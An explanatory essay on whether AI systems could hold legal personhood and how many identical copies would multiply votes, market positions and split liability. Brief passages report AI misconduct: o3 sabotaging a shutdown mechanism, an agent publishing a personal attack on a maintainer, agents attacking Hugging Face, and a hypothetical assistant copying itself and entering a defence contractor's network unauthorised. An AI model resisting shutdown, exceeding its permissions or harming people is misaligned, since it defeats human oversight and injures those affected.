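# Legal status for AI systems and the effects of many identical copies holding it

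## Legal persons, AI models and their copies

Lawyers have debated since at least the early 1990s whether the law should let an AI system own property, make contracts, go to court, speak or even vote in its own name, and on what terms. Present-day systems add a difficulty, because an operator can run thousands of copies of one system at once, and every copy could in principle hold whatever rights the law gave to the first. Existing rules about rights developed around human beings, whom nobody can duplicate, and around companies, which human beings set up and run.

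### Legal personhood as a bundle

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. An entity either is a legal person or is not, but legal persons differ greatly in the rights and duties they hold. An adult of sound mind holds nearly all those a legal system provides. A newborn can inherit a house but cannot sell it or vote. A company can buy a house, sue and be convicted of crimes, but it cannot marry. The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person under an Act of 2017, and human guardians act for it. Lawyers therefore often picture personhood as a bundle in which a legislature can include or omit each right or duty. An entity's legal status is the particular bundle it holds, which can be narrow or broad.

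Legal systems recognize two kinds of persons. A natural person is a human being, who qualifies by being born and holds rights for their own sake. A juristic person, such as a company, is one that the law creates for practical ends. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) links natural persons to inherent reasons for personhood, which appeal to the entity's moral worth, and juristic persons to instrumental reasons, which appeal to convenience. For example, letting one name hold the assets and the debts helps trade and helps courts assign responsibility.

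Much confusion about the legal status of AI comes from using reasons for making a system liable to argue for protecting it, or the reverse. For an AI system to pay for the damage it causes, it must be able to hold money and be sued, whether or not it feels anything. People who think a system can suffer want the law to protect it from harm, and letting it hold money doesn't do that.

*Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) traces the juristic person to Roman law, under which towns and religious institutions could act as legal subjects. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) starts from a commentary on Church law that Pope Innocent IV wrote in 1250, the traditional source of the term *persona ficta*, or fictional person. The practice is probably older than the term. Innocent was trying to explain how a monastery could hold rights, and part of his answer was that its rights differ in kind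 from a human being's because it has no soul.

Legal personhood meant that land and debts stayed with a monastery when its members died. Guilds also relied on it, as did the joint-stock companies of the seventeenth century, which also wanted to limit the risk to their investors. In 1819 the US Supreme Court described a corporation as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law".

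Theorists have never agreed on what a juristic person is. One account treats a company as shorthand for a web of agreements among its members, another as purely a creation of the state, and a third as a real entity with interests distinct from those of its members. The philosopher John Dewey observed a century ago, as Chesterman recounts, that courts and legislatures do their work without settling the question. This history supports legal personhood for AI in one respect, since it removes the objection that only a being with a mind can be a legal person. But it also weakens the case by showing that legislatures created juristic persons because some human group had a use for them. Chesterman stresses that a company is a group of people whose decisions can be traced to someone, while an AI system is a thing that people made.

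The category of natural persons has also grown, though more slowly. Roman law treated slaves as property, and English common law once merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's. Attempts to extend the category beyond humans have mostly failed. When the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees named Tommy and Kiko, the courts accepted that the animals were intelligent but refused, reasoning that rights come with duties that a chimpanzee cannot bear. Critics answered that infants and people in comas bear no duties either. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

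### Four groups of entitlements

Hoel and Aguirre divide a person's rights into powers, such as voting and holding property, and protections, such as freedom from torture. A finer division is useful for thinking about copies, because the number of holders affects some rights differently from others.

Private-law powers are the powers to own property, make contracts and sue. They concern money and things, and the supply of these does not grow just because more entities can own them. Political rights, above all the vote, are counted per holder, so each new holder dilutes the influence of the rest. Freedoms such as speech fall in between, because one speaker does not reduce anyone else's right to speak, but all speakers compete for the same listeners. Protections limit what others may do to the holder, and for humans they cover life, liberty and bodily integrity. The nearest equivalent for an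 AI system would be a right not to be deleted or switched off by its operator, and each additional holder would add to the burden on whoever has to keep these systems running.

| Holder | Private-law powers | Political rights | Freedoms | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult citizen | Full | Votes and stands for office | Full | Life, liberty, bodily integrity |
| Child | Owns and inherits; an adult usually contracts and sues on the child's behalf | No vote until voting age | Speech, within limits | As for an adult, plus a claim to care |
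| Company | Nearly full | No vote, with rare local exceptions | Vary by country; wide in the United States | Its property, but its owners or a court can wind it up |
| Whanganui River | Guardians exercise them | None | None in practice | The river's health and wellbeing |

A legislature does not have to grant a whole group of rights at once. It could let an AI system own property and give it nothing else. But the groups affect each other. A protection is of little use unless the holder, or someone acting for it, can go to court, and a holder with money can pay for a great deal of speech.

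### How one model becomes many

A model is a trained AI system defined by its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A large model has many billions of them. A language model receives text in small chunks called tokens. The software turns the tokens into numbers, runs those through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and calculates a probability for each token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are set during training, which is slow and expensive. They normally stay fixed afterwards, so a conversation with the model does not change them.

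An AI model's weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly for the price of the storage. A second operator who receives the file immediately has everything the training produced. Humans cannot copy what they have learned in this way. Even identical twins, who share their genes, must each learn to read.

Operators do not need a new file for each conversation. A server can load one set of weights and process the current step of many conversations as a batch, in a single pass, while keeping each conversation's data separate. Counting files would therefore badly undercount conversations. The useful unit is the instance, meaning one running copy of a model with its own instructions, conversation and memory. Identical copies here are instances with the same weights, whether they run from one file or many.

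Two such instances share whatever they acquired in training, including skills, general knowledge, habits of response and blind spots. They can differ in their instructions, in what users have told them, and in the tools and documents they can access. The software also usually picks each token partly at random, so two instances given the same request may produce different text after a few words.

What one instance learns during its work also doesn't reach the others unless something passes it on. Cursor, a coding software company, had to build a way for its agents to share what they learn. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* described a folder of notes, with a fixed length limit, that Cursor's agents maintain for one another and that every new agent receives when it starts. Because the weights are frozen, later agents rely on these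 notes to benefit from what surprised earlier ones.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes three levels of copying. An operator who copies only the weights gets a system with the same abilities but no particular job. Copying the system prompt too, which contains the operator's standing instructions, produces a second system with the same job. If the operator also copies the entire conversation so far, the new instance starts with the same history as the old one, including any promise just made to a customer. The two histories then diverge, and it is unclear which instance, if either, is the original.

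Conversely, an agent's work can continue while its weights change. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical agent that starts on one version of Anthropic's Claude and later gets updated weights, a modified prompt and a new conversation. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it moved a large team of agents to a newer version of their model partway through a job. Writers disagree about which of these things a law would have to name as the AI, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six candidates, including the weights and the character.

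### Agents that start agents

An agent is an instance that a program runs in a loop with tools. It can search, run code or send a message, then look at the result and decide on the next step. One of its tools can start another agent. The first agent writes instructions for part of its task, and the software passes them to a new agent, which works in a separate conversation and sends back the result. Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code offer this (Zhang, 2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*). In Cursor's system, planner agents split a goal into smaller tasks, split those again where necessary, and assign them to worker agents. The person who set the goal need not approve each new agent or know how many there were.

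These teams can mix models with different weights, as when Cursor pairs a strong model for planning with cheaper ones for the work. But the agents in the largest recent teams were mostly clones, according to Understanding AI's October 2026 article *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. The article also describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents sorted themselves into teams without being prompted during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

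The best-documented figure for the size of a single team comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI set groups of agents, all running on one internal model, to work on famous open problems in mathematics. The group that proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents launched, and the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in the process. A related problem took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours.

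Cost limits how many copies are run. Zhang compared single coding agents with agents that could delegate to parallel subagents. On randomly drawn tasks, delegation raised the pass rate on hidden tests by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost, though it helped more on hard tasks. Understanding AI cites Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5, in which most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten, while a hundred agents mainly reached similar results sooner.

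The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, quoted in the same article, measures this with a parameter λ that economists use for human teams. If N agents do a job N^λ times as fast as one agent, then λ = 1 means that the agents don't slow each other down. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and at those values 10,000 agents would be roughly 100 to 630 times as fast as one. Entitlements granted per head, such as votes, don't diminish in this way, because the ten-thousandth vote counts as much as the first.

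The total number of agents could still become very large. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, count one continuously running session of a model as one agent. They estimate how many AI chips could be supplied with memory from projected shipments from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. The hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. For comparison, the United States has 342 million people. These are estimates of capacity, and the number of agents actually at work will depend on how fast data centres are built and whether there is enough work for the agents.

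### AI systems in today's law

These agents do not need to be legal persons to do business. Programs already make trades and contracts, and statutes such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States make these binding on the human or company that uses the program. Chesterman compares the program to a pen, since a writer is bound even by a slip of the pen. Roman law allowed a slave to trade with a fund called the *peculium*, although it classed the slave as property. Some writers propose this as a model for AI, but Chesterman considers it a poor precedent because it is a discarded part of the law of slavery.

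A few governments have made gestures toward AI personhood. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, and Tokyo gave a chatbot a form of residency. That year the European Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman dismisses all this as publicity, and the European proposal was not adopted. Baeyaert found in 2025 that the European Union, the United States and China all regulate the people and companies behind AI systems and decline to recognise the systems themselves as persons.

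As of early December 2026, no country's law recognises an AI system as a legal person in its own right. In November, Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four US states that prohibit AI personhood. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports a bill to the same effect. Delaware's plan for a company run by an AI agent is still a draft.

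## The argument that one is harmless and many are not

Most objections to AI personhood would apply even if the world contained only one AI system, but the objection from copying depends on there being many. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI, Brakel (2026) points out that each river is unique and that a company acts only as fast as the people who direct it. An AI system, by contrast, could become thousands or millions of near-identical versions overnight, with essentially the same interests. The principle of one person, one vote assumes that nobody can mass-produce persons. Brakel sees a similar problem with free speech, because speaking takes a human time and effort but requires almost none from an AI system.

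The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. One AI system with legal status adds one holder of rights, which existing law can absorb.
2. Copies of an AI system are quick and cheap to make.
3. Each copy receives the same status as the first.
4. The law grants some entitlements per holder, so their total grows with the number of copies.
5. Copies tend to act alike.

Many copies with legal status would therefore have effects that differ in kind from the effects of one. An effect that nobody could find by examining a single holder is called a scale effect.

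The phrase "differ in kind" is justified where the law contains a threshold. Without one, a million small effects might add up only to a large effect. A candidate needs a majority to win, for example, and a debtor either can or cannot pay. A million more holders can decide such an outcome every time, although one more almost never does.

The argument involves three mechanisms, which depend on different premises. The first is the multiplication of entitlements, as when every copy has a vote, and it depends on premises 2, 3 and 4. The second is correlated behaviour, as when every copy makes the same mistake at the same time. It depends on premises 2 and 5 and needs no legal premise. The third is the splitting of responsibility. Duties and debts also belong to each holder separately, so liability for harm that one wealthy owner would have paid for may be divided among many holders who can each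 pay very little. This can happen even if the copies behave quite differently. Proof that copies disagree as much as people do would therefore rule out only the second mechanism.

### Robot citizens and other single cases

The one famous test of premise 1 is Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia, made at a summit meant to attract foreign investors, according to WGBH's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017). DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* reports that the culture and information ministry confirmed the grant but did not reply when reporters asked what benefits came with it. Those benefits could have been substantial, since Saudi citizens are entitled to generous yearly payments from oil revenue and the kingdom rarely naturalises foreigners. Hadeel Shaikh, a Saudi mother whose daughter lacks citizenship, told Reuters that the news had hit a sore spot.

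The legal scholar Szentgáli-Tóth, in *Robotic personhood and its potential impact to democracy*, treats the grant of citizenship to Sophia as a political and commercial gesture and lists the questions it left open. Citizenship law relies on a date and place of birth, and a robot's date of birth might be the day someone first switched it on. It is unclear whether such a citizen comes of age eighteen years later, or where it resides. A World Economic Forum commentary (2017) raised a more practical difficulty, which was that nobody had said whether the robot or its manufacturer would be making the choice if Sophia could vote.

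Sophia is not known to have voted, paid tax, owned property or gone to court as a Saudi citizen. The case is consistent with premise 1 but is very weak evidence for it, because nobody exercised the status, and an unexercised status is harmless however many systems hold it.

The European Parliament's "electronic persons" would have been a better test if the EU had adopted them, because the proposed status was for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots", a class of unlimited size. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an extract from a 2026 book against AI personhood, hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter that called legal personality for robots inappropriate under any model. The resolution's wording matters for premise 1 because legislatures usually grant status to a class of entities. "One AI with legal status" therefore describes a publicity event like Sophia's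 better than anything a statute would be likely to create.

A single legal person can have large effects. The Dutch East India Company became a legal person in 1602, one of the first modern companies to do so, and Brakel notes that many legal systems then copied the arrangement. The company also had its own soldiers and colonies. A single AI legal person could also act on a large scale. If the law treated a whole model as one person, that person could take part in ten thousand conversations at once. Premise 1 is plausible for a single system with narrow powers and modest means, but much less plausible for one without those limits.

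### Hoel and Aguirre's case against the first grant

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, think even a narrow first grant of legal status would be a disaster because of what would follow. They discuss the natural and juristic routes to personhood in turn.

They argue that to qualify as a natural person, an AI system would need a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and includes strongly positive and negative feelings. They think present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious and, even if conscious, would have the wrong kind of consciousness. The swarm-like nature of frontier systems increasingly makes this problem worse. For example, a team of ten thousand agents might share weights, trade millions of messages and stop when the job is done. Nothing in such a team obviously corresponds to one individual who persists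 and for whom things go well or badly.

This point about swarms gives the argument from copying only limited support. It is a reason to deny AI agents natural personhood, but not juristic status, since companies have that status without having experiences. It also weakens the case for fearing cloned voters, because if the copies in a swarm are not separate subjects, a law that reserved rights for separate subjects would not give each copy a vote. Cloned voters would be a danger only if legislators granted political rights on some other basis, such as registration or the ability to converse convincingly.

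The slippery slope argument applies to the juristic route. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026), a summary of the paper, describes how it might happen. A state such as Delaware lets an AI agent run a company. The AI can then use the many person-like rights that companies have gained over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. AI systems are much easier to see as human than companies are, and they can argue loudly for themselves. Some of them will use whatever rights they have to "ratchet" toward full personhood, whether or not they deserve it. Once they have the vote, they can outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

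The early part of this story is well supported but needs one correction. A company's manager does not own the company's rights, and a human chief executive who directs a political donation is spending the company's money. An AI manager would be in the same position. It would have real influence, but if the company had human owners, they could still remove it.

The later steps are predictions, and the evidence for them is mixed. People do form attachments to AI systems. Brakel describes a "Save 4o" campaign in early 2026 against OpenAI replacing a model, and a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that more than a hundred people attended. Some groups already want the final step. The United Foundation for AI Rights has compared bans on AI personhood to the laws that once denied women the vote. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "non-human corporations". But in a June 2026 poll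 of registered US voters, 77% said that AI should always remain a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Several US states have passed laws against AI personhood.

The history of companies is the best available test of how far a juristic person's rights tend to grow. In four hundred years companies have gained the right to own property and bring lawsuits, a good deal of free speech and great political influence, but almost nowhere the vote. That limit may be little comfort if the main effect of corporate rights has been to weaken those of workers, consumers and voters, as *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues. The paper considers corporate rights the closest analogy to robot rights. History therefore supports the claim that a juristic person's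 rights tend to grow, but it is an assumption that they grow to match those of a human being. That assumption depends heavily on AI systems being better advocates for themselves than companies were, even though companies had very good lawyers.

How easily rights for one system lead to rights for many may depend on why the first system received them. Scholars usually base an AI's entitlements on its individual characteristics, and Fasel, in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, argues that this approach is the main source of the threat to human status. *Artificial Persons* (2026) takes this approach, proposing that an AI system's claim to personhood should depend largely on two moral powers, one of which is the ability to form and revise a conception of the good. If one system had that ability because of its weights, every other system with the same weights would presumably have it too, and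 treating them differently would need a special reason. Basing status on a trait therefore entails premise 3. Granting it for convenience does not, because a legislature that created one AI company to solve a practical problem would have no obligation to create another for the next applicant.

Hoel's broadest claim is that giving AI rights inherently means losing control of it, because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. Alexander and Simon (2026), of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, dispute this in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They take the hardest case, a future system that is a natural person with something like a right to continued existence, and apply the ordinary methods of US law for balancing rights and ensuring due process. They conclude that permanent deletion might be hard to justify, but that a reversible suspension, which stores the system's weights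 and current state, would be lawful in almost every situation where safety called for it, subject to periodic or continual review.

This is a good answer to the claim that rights and an off-switch exclude each other, but it is less reassuring when there are many copies. Each person is ordinarily entitled to their own procedure, so a regulator who suspended ten thousand AI persons might owe ten thousand reviews. One hearing for all of them would be far cheaper, but a court would first have to accept that the copies' cases were the same, even though their instructions and histories might differ.

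### Companies, children and copies

The law already accommodates growth in the number of persons, and few people think that births threaten democracy. AI copies differ partly because they can multiply much faster. A human population growing at 1% a year takes about 70 years to double, and a newborn usually waits eighteen years to vote, while an operator with spare chips can double the number of running instances almost at once. Copies are also easier to control. Parents are unlikely to get all their children to vote the same way, but an operator writes the instructions for every copy.

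Premise 2 is weaker for running copies than for stored ones, because the cost of hardware limits how many copies can run but not how many can be stored. If a stored copy could hold legal status, and with it an entitlement granted to each holder, the cost of computing would no longer limit how many holders someone could create.

Companies are a closer comparison to AI systems than children are, since anyone who pays the fees can form them in bulk. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, some scholars think that existing forms such as the limited liability company (LLC) are flexible enough to accommodate a computer program. Legal persons can therefore already be mass-produced, so the argument needs more than the fact that AI systems would be numerous.

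The supply of people has limited what companies can do. One person can register a thousand shell companies but can't run them all at once. To have them all negotiate, sue and publish at the same time, that person must hire staff, who cost money and sometimes refuse or talk to the press. AI agents remove this limit, because each newly registered entity could come with its own tireless worker. Bulk incorporation and bulk labour are each familiar, but combining them makes premise 2 more serious for AI than for companies.

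Premise 3 is the least secure of the five because it describes a choice that a legislature has yet to make. Humans acquire their status automatically at birth, while companies acquire theirs through registration, which an official can refuse. Each new copy of an AI system would be a new person if status were automatic, but a state that required registration could stop at one per model or per operator. The robot Sophia's citizenship, for example, did not extend to the next robot built. The argument from copying is therefore strongest against automatic recognition based on traits, and weaker against registration that an official can refuse.

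Premise 4 is true of votes but not of wealth. Giving a thousand penniless copies the right to own property doesn't give them any wealth. On premise 5, copies that share weights are almost certainly alike to some degree, but how much has to be measured. For example, two of them may be working for opposite sides of a lawsuit.

### What status adds

Much of what people fear from large numbers of AI agents could happen without any change in the law. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes an AI agent that researched Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer, and published a personal attack on him after he rejected code it had submitted. The agent's owner later got in touch anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. Hedges's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* recounts a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by more than 1,000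 agents, which had no legal status either.

A fair test of the argument therefore keeps the number of copies and their work the same and changes just their legal status. Only the additional harm caused by that status counts against personhood, since harm that would occur without it belongs to the debate about deploying AI at scale.

By this test, legal status makes a fairly small difference to speech, and it would add less to the amount of machine-written speech than to the difficulty of regulating it. A company can already flood a forum with machine-written comments, and AI companies already claim constitutional protection for what their systems write. Character.AI, facing a wrongful-death suit over a fourteen-year-old boy, argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive its chatbot's words. A federal judge in Florida did not accept the argument in May 2025 (Schneier, 2026,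 *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*), but OpenAI has made a similar one in another case. If AI systems had free-speech rights of their own, they would not need to rely on those of a company or its customers. Brakel expects that they would also go to court on their own behalf, even against modest rules such as a duty to label AI-generated content.

Voting is the opposite case, because AI agents cannot vote today, however many there are. Any effect of cloned voters would therefore come entirely from their legal status.

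Legal status could make it harder or easier to hold someone responsible when an AI system harms other people. The Truthdig essay warns of "responsibility laundering", in which humans escape responsibility by blaming the bot. Brakel fears that a firm would set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm would not take itself, and let it fail. Both worries assume that someone can be held to account now, but Shambaugh's experience suggests that often no one can. A registered AI person with its own money would at least have given Shambaugh a named party to sue. But most of that benefit comes from the registration and the money rather than from legal personhood. Hoel and Aguirre recommend registering AI systems without making them persons, and a state could also require owners to insure them.

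This example combines the three mechanisms. Suppose a firm divides $100 million among a thousand trading agents running on one model, giving each $100,000. They trade copper on an exchange that requires a deposit of $10,000 per contract. The exchange limits each trader to 2,000 contracts and counts everything one firm controls as a single trader's holding.

While the agents are tools, every contract belongs to the firm. The firm has enough money for 10,000 contracts, but the limit allows it only 2,000. One morning the model misreads a government announcement and all the agents sell together. The price drops, though they sell at most 2,000 contracts. In a separate mishap, 200 of the agents promise deliveries they cannot make. Each failure costs a buyer $400,000, for a total of $80 million. The buyers sue the firm, which can pay them in full.

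Suppose instead that one AI system owned the whole $100 million in its own name and ran the same thousand agents. The limit would still be 2,000 contracts, and the buyers would still get their money.

The outcome changes if each agent is a legal person with its own $100,000 and no owner. Each can afford only ten contracts, far below the limit, but together they can hold 10,000. The agents are no more alike than before, but the same misreading can now lead them to put up to five times as many contracts on the market. After the failed deliveries, the 200 agents at fault owe $80 million and have $20 million between them. The buyers lose the remaining $60 million, while the other 800 agents keep their $80 million.

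| Who holds the $100 million | Most contracts held | Unpaid debts |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, with 1,000 agents as tools | 2,000 | None |
| One AI legal person running 1,000 agents | 2,000 | None |
| 1,000 companies owned by one firm, with one agent each | 2,000 | $60 million |
| 1,000 AI legal persons that nobody owns | 10,000 | $60 million |

On these numbers, one AI legal person is harmless but a thousand are not. However, the third row shows that a firm could leave the same $60 million unpaid today by forming a thousand ordinary companies, unless a court made the parent pay. AI personhood would add nothing to that loss. It would add the extra 8,000 contracts, because the exchange enforces its limit by looking for the firm behind the accounts, and agents that nobody owns have no such firm. To keep its limit effective, the exchange would have to add up holdings by model instead of by owner.

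## Which thing would hold the status: the model, the running copy or a company

Which unit holds legal status determines how large many effects of scale can get. A million identical copies would be one person if the law gave status to their shared weights, and a million persons if it gave status to each running copy. If it gave status to teams of agents, or to companies that agents run, the same copies might amount to forty persons or four thousand. Similarly, an exchange that added up holdings by model would treat a thousand trading agents running on the same model as a single trader, though nothing about the agents requires this.

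*How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, opens with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's AI service and work alongside some cheap open-source agents that probe nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the householder because one of these systems had used a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and the logs list a version of the assistant that nobody admits to running. A court could count the assistant and its copies as one actor or as eighteen, and it could treat the open-source agents as actors too or as extensions of the rest.

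### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law has two separate jobs. One is thin identity, which means tying an AI system's act to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know which customer is behind an account. This is difficult partly because anyone who might be liable for an agent has a reason to make it hard to trace, and starting another instance is far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company.

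Thick identity distinguishes AI agents by their goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. The article argues that this is needed, using Walmart as an example. If an employee goes on a murderous rampage, a legal system that allowed lawsuits only against Walmart would be a poor one, because the employee knows the plan and can stop it without giving anything up. An AI agent's owner is often in Walmart's position, unable to check every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. A penalty can work even if the agent isn't conscious, as long as it pursues goals and changes its behavior when the consequences change.

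A penalty fails if it is aimed at the wrong unit, which the article illustrates with identical twins named Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law needs to treat them as two people. But suppose that both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes, and may give her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. The law can deter these twins only by treating them as one and punishing both. A court in Brazil did something similar when it ordered identical twins to both pay child support, after a DNA test could not show which was the father and neither would admit it.

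Twins can look equally alike whatever each of them cares about. A court therefore can't use shared weights to decide whether to treat two AI copies as one agent. It would need to know whether each copy treats the other's success as its own.

There is a little evidence on whether AI models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction was to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself", an effect that appeared only in o3. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. *How to Count AIs* takes this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but a prompt about a last surviving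 copy also resembles the start of a familiar kind of story, which a language model may simply continue.

Developers may also be able to change what a system treats as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models were trained on five different accounts of what "I" refers to: the weights, the instance, the model family, a goal or a preference. Each account had its own rules for what counts as persisting or ceasing to exist. If such training changes behaviour, a law that punished instances might have no effect on a system trained to identify with its whole model family. Similarly, Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its models, made partly to reduce resistance to shutdown, gives a system a reason to accept shutdown only if the system's goals belong to the weights and not to a single conversation.

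*How to Count AIs* lists six difficulties in finding the right unit. Agents work in swarms, and they cooperate with agents built on other companies' models. An agent's parts can change one at a time until none of the originals remain. Some agents exist for seconds and others for years. Operators can copy an agent in whole or in part. Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights or infer them from its behaviour, because two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals. This last difficulty is the most serious for thick identity, because it would remain even if everyone agreed on the right definition.

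A legislature might avoid the problem by making owners pay for all the harm their agents do, even when the owners are not at fault. Owners would then have a reason to choose safer agents. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) regard strict liability and compulsory insurance as workable for current systems. Thick identity is needed most where an owner is dead, abroad or bankrupt, or where an agent is so independent that pressure on its owner hardly affects it.

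### What a person talks to

Chalmers addresses the same problem from the user's perspective in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that people converse with a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, not with an abstract model or a piece of hardware.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the reasoning. The model is a poor candidate because it is an abstract function that does not change as a conversation develops, and it behaves very differently in different settings. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one step of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip works on many conversations at once. A better candidate is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines it uses. But a service may switch models halfway through a conversation, so Chalmers settles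 on the thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer to identify the individual with the virtual instance. As a model reads and writes, it stores internal data about each token and uses that data in processing every later one. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. These links carry much more information than the transcript, and they are lost when the model changes. On this view, a new individual begins at that point, even if the user notices nothing.

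Others doubt that anything persists. Jonathan Birch, whose work Beckmann and Butlin discuss, thinks the links between successive steps are too weak, and calls the apparent conversation partner an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the characters in these conversations against Birch's argument. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that someone could switch between two models at every token and probably still get coherent text. If so, a thread has no natural parts larger than a single token.

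There could also be fewer minds than running copies. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that a mind is the machinery in a model that produces a particular character, such as the helpful assistant. One mind would then be present on every server running that model. Two users could tell it contradictory things and it would believe both, which they compare to a human who believes different things at different times. A court would find this less strange than a philosopher might, because people sometimes make conflicting promises, and the law usually holds them to both and awards damages to whoever is let down.

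Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to these entities, meaning that their behaviour can be interpreted as if they had beliefs, and Congdon quotes him as accepting that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map qualifies too. His answer may be enough to identify the other party to a contract, since courts generally go by what words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, but it does little to show which entity deserves protection for its own sake.

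The law can use different units for different purposes. Beckmann and Butlin cite an argument by Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt that language models can be counted at different levels in different contexts. The law already treats companies this way. When a creditor wants to be paid, a subsidiary is usually separate from its parent, but competition authorities often treat the two as one business.

### Eleven copies and one lease

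Suppose an AI agent with $110,000 rents a warehouse for two years at $5,000 a month, under a lease that forbids storing fuel. After three months its operator makes ten copies of the agent, including its instructions, notes and the conversation in which it agreed to the lease, so eleven agents now have a record of signing. One of the copies accepts a delivery of fuel, which leaks and does $60,000 of damage. The landlord's legal position depends on whether the model, a running copy or a company became the tenant.

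If the tenant is the set of weights, the landlord has an easy case, because the same model signed the lease and broke it, through different instances. But thousands of unrelated instances of that model are then the tenant too, and a judgment could reach whatever money the model holds through any of them. Deleting or retraining the weights as a punishment would also affect every other user. If the weights are free to download, any stranger could start an instance and sign contracts in the model's name. And if the landlord's letting agent ran on the same model, the model would have made a contract with itself, which the law generally does not allow.

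Giving the status to the instance creates the opposite problem. On a strict reading, only the original agreed to the lease, so the landlord could sue the copy that stored the fuel for damaging property but not for breaking the lease. If the operator then closes the original conversation, the tenant ceases to exist with 21 months left on the lease. If each copy instead inherited the lease, eleven tenants would each have a claim to occupy the same warehouse. Shutting down the copy at fault would also be a weak punishment if ten others were pursuing the same goal.

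In objecting to legal personhood for today's AI systems, Alexander and colleagues ask which instance would hold it when an operator runs several. They also warn that one company might create hundreds of AI "persons", each producing copyrighted works very quickly, though they add that humans who held copyright in work made with AI could produce a similar volume. For some future systems, they favour the status of a natural person, with a court or agency issuing an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. The certificate would give each recognised system a clear record, but it would not limit the number of such systems, because a status based on a system's nature would extend to its copies.

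A persistent agent is a more promising tenant. It consists of a thread and its stored notes, accounts and passwords, and it can outlast both a single conversation and a single model. Copying is still a problem. Under Chalmers's definition, an instance succeeds another if it receives the other's conversation as its context. All eleven agents here have received the same conversation, so all eleven are successors, but eleven different things can't all be identical to the one that signed. Philosophers call this branching and have argued about it for decades.

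A court could identify the tenant by looking for something the operator can't duplicate, such as the bank account or an entry in a public register. Whichever agent controls the account would be the tenant, and the other ten would be either its helpers or outsiders. This gives the landlord a name and some money to pursue. It also tempts the operator to leave the lease with one agent and move the money to another. Courts would have to deal with that under the law of fraudulent transfers, which lets them reverse payments made to cheat creditors.

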